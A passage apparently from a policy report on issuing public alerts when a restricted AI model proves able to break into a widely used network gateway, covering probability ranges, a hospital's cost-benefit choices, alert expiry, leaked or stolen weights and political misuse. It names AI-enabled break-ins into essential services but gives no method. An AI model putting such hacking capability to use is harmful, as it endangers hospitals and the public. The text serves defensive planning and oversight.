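| Likelihood | An organisation without the fix has a chance of 3 to 20 in 1,000 of a break-in that stops an essential service by 31 August, compared with 1 in 1,000 in an ordinary three months; the danger is highest towards the end |
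| Confidence | High that the model can do this, moderate about when open-weight models will match it, low about how many attacks will follow |
| Audience | Organisations that use the gateway, with a separate message for the public |
| Advice to operators | Install the fix by 30 June. If you cannot, watch the gateway day and night, and rehearse disconnecting it |
| Advice to the public | You do not need to do anything new. Nobody will telephone you about this alert, so hang up on anyone who does |
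| Ending | Officials review the alert on 31 August, and it lapses unless the trigger still applies and more than 5% of users lack the fix; it cannot run past 31 October |

Officials would also withdraw the alert at once if new tests proved the finding wrong, and replace it with a warning if attacks began or the restricted weights leaked.

Holding the alert until the fix is ready keeps attackers from learning about the weakness before operators can remove it. The alert also comes a month before the earliest date an open-weight model is likely to catch up.

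The confidence statement has three parts because the evidence for each differs so much in strength. Officials have seen the model break into the gateway. They have only a few past models from which to estimate when others will match it, and no record of what attackers do next. If they gave a single level of confidence, readers might doubt the test result or trust the attack forecast too much.

Operators can use the experts' range of probabilities even though it is wide. Suppose a hospital cannot install the fix until the autumn, and a serious break-in would cost it £30 million. Watching the gateway day and night for three months costs £30,000 and would stop half of such break-ins, so it is worthwhile if their probability is above 0.2%. The probability in an ordinary three months is only 0.1%, but even the bottom of the experts' range is above the threshold. Disconnecting the gateway would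 cost another £500,000 and stop the other half, which is worthwhile only if the probability is above about 3.3%, higher than the top of the range. The hospital should therefore watch the gateway and leave it connected.

### Testing the alert

Suppose that by 31 August all but 200 of the 10,000 organisations that use the gateway have installed the fix, and none of the 200 has had a serious break-in. The alert lapses, and officials can contact those 200 directly.

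This quiet outcome is more informative than a quiet week after an earthquake, because there were 200 separate targets. If each had faced a 20 in 1,000 chance of a break-in, the probability that all would escape was less than 2%, so the top of the range was probably too high. At 3 in 1,000 the probability was 55%, and at the ordinary 1 in 1,000 it was 82%. These two probabilities are too close to show whether the alert had been necessary. The evidence would also be weaker than these figures imply, because attackers often use the same method on many targets, so break-ins tend to cluster.

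The alert may also have prevented attacks, whereas an advisory cannot prevent an earthquake. Officials should therefore count attempted break-ins as well as successful ones, perhaps by setting up decoy gateways.

Suppose that 3,000 organisations still lack the fix on 31 August. A new open-weight model came out in July, but it cannot yet break into the gateway. Officials expect a model that can do so within two months, so the trigger still applies and they renew the alert until 31 October. They publish the test result, the number of gateways without the fix and a revised probability. The UK AISI and CAISI have shown that such tests can be quick. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, and in their assessment AISI and CAISI refer to that publication as still to come.

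The October limit is the hardest part of the design to defend, because an unprotected gateway will be at least as dangerous in November. But the hospital cannot keep up a night watch indefinitely, so the limit sets a date by which it must have installed the fix, replaced the gateway or disconnected it. After that date, the advice to take one of these steps is permanent.

If somebody posted the restricted model's weights online on 20 June, attackers would no longer have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up, so officials would replace the alert with a warning the same day. If experts then put the chance of a serious break-in at 5%, disconnecting the gateway would prevent another £750,000 of loss on average, at an extra cost of £500,000. The hospital should therefore disconnect it, which would be much easier if its staff had rehearsed.

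If someone steals a model's weights, officials can respond before the weights appear online only if somebody tells them about the theft. A 24-hour reporting rule would help, but Ortega designed his for models already released to the public, so it might not cover a restricted model. Mehta includes theft among the things companies would report about their internal systems. Neither rule helps if the company has not noticed the theft.

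The confidential notice to the manufacturer could also leak before the fix exists, perhaps in April. Secrecy would then no longer protect anyone, so officials should publish whatever temporary protective measures they can offer.

### Would something else work better than a public alert?

Some security specialists would prefer permanent guidance to alerts. An organisation that installs every fix within days hardly needs an alert, and the Five Eyes agencies admitted in June 2026 that their advice was not new. Permanent guidance is better for most AI hazards, including the general improvement in models' hacking ability. Alerts are useful only for temporary precautions, such as the hospital's night watch. Because alerts would then be rare, officials would need to practise issuing them.

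Others would warn only the defenders. This is clearly right when no fix exists or when only one organisation is in danger, but it becomes less practical as more organisations need to be warned. If 1,000 organisations receive a notice and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Officials also cannot list every small clinic that bought a gateway. In the example, they therefore tell the manufacturer first and everybody else when the fix is ready.

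The fear that alerts would become political is harder to answer. Mehta warns that a government could use a safety reporting system to spy on companies' abilities, force them to cooperate with intelligence services or punish those that fall out of favour. With public alerts, a minister might also be tempted to bring forward an alert about Chinese open-weight models to help restrict them, or to delay one that would embarrass a company at home.

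Companies might also welcome alerts as advertising. Officials could reduce this benefit by leaving out the developer's name. An alert can tell the hospital which gateway to fix without identifying the model that broke into it. Journalists would probably find out the developer's name, but the government would not have publicized it.

A published trigger is the best protection against alerts being timed for political reasons, especially if officials announce when an event has not met it, as the JMA did in June 2026. Mehta suggests legal limits on how the government may use companies' reports, an oversight board that includes companies and civil society, and an end date for the whole scheme unless legislators renew it. A determined government could still get around all of these safeguards.

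### Who could issue an alert credibly?

The developer should supply evidence but not issue the alert, because it has too much to gain or lose. An AI institute could run the tests and estimate the probability. The national cyber security agency, which already knows how to reach operators, could write the advice and publish the alert. The JMA and the Cabinet Office share the work in much the same way.

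Britain already has both bodies, and AISI has the advantage of testing American models as a foreign institute. CAISI is in a weaker position. The Federation of American Scientists praised its tests and its reputation with industry and government, but noted that its budget in mid-2025 was about $10 million, roughly a tenth of AISI's. Mehta points out that CAISI has no power to make companies report incidents and that the government redirected it towards standards and innovation in 2025.

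AISI and CAISI could issue findings together, as they did for Kimi K3. Requiring both governments to agree would make a politically motivated alert less likely but could delay a necessary one. Readers outside the two countries might still suspect them of bias against a Chinese model. If the model is open-weight, the institutes can address that suspicion by publishing their method, because anyone can download the model and repeat the test. Outsiders cannot do this with a restricted model, so the alert should state who tested it, what access the company gave them and whether the company had any say over what they published.
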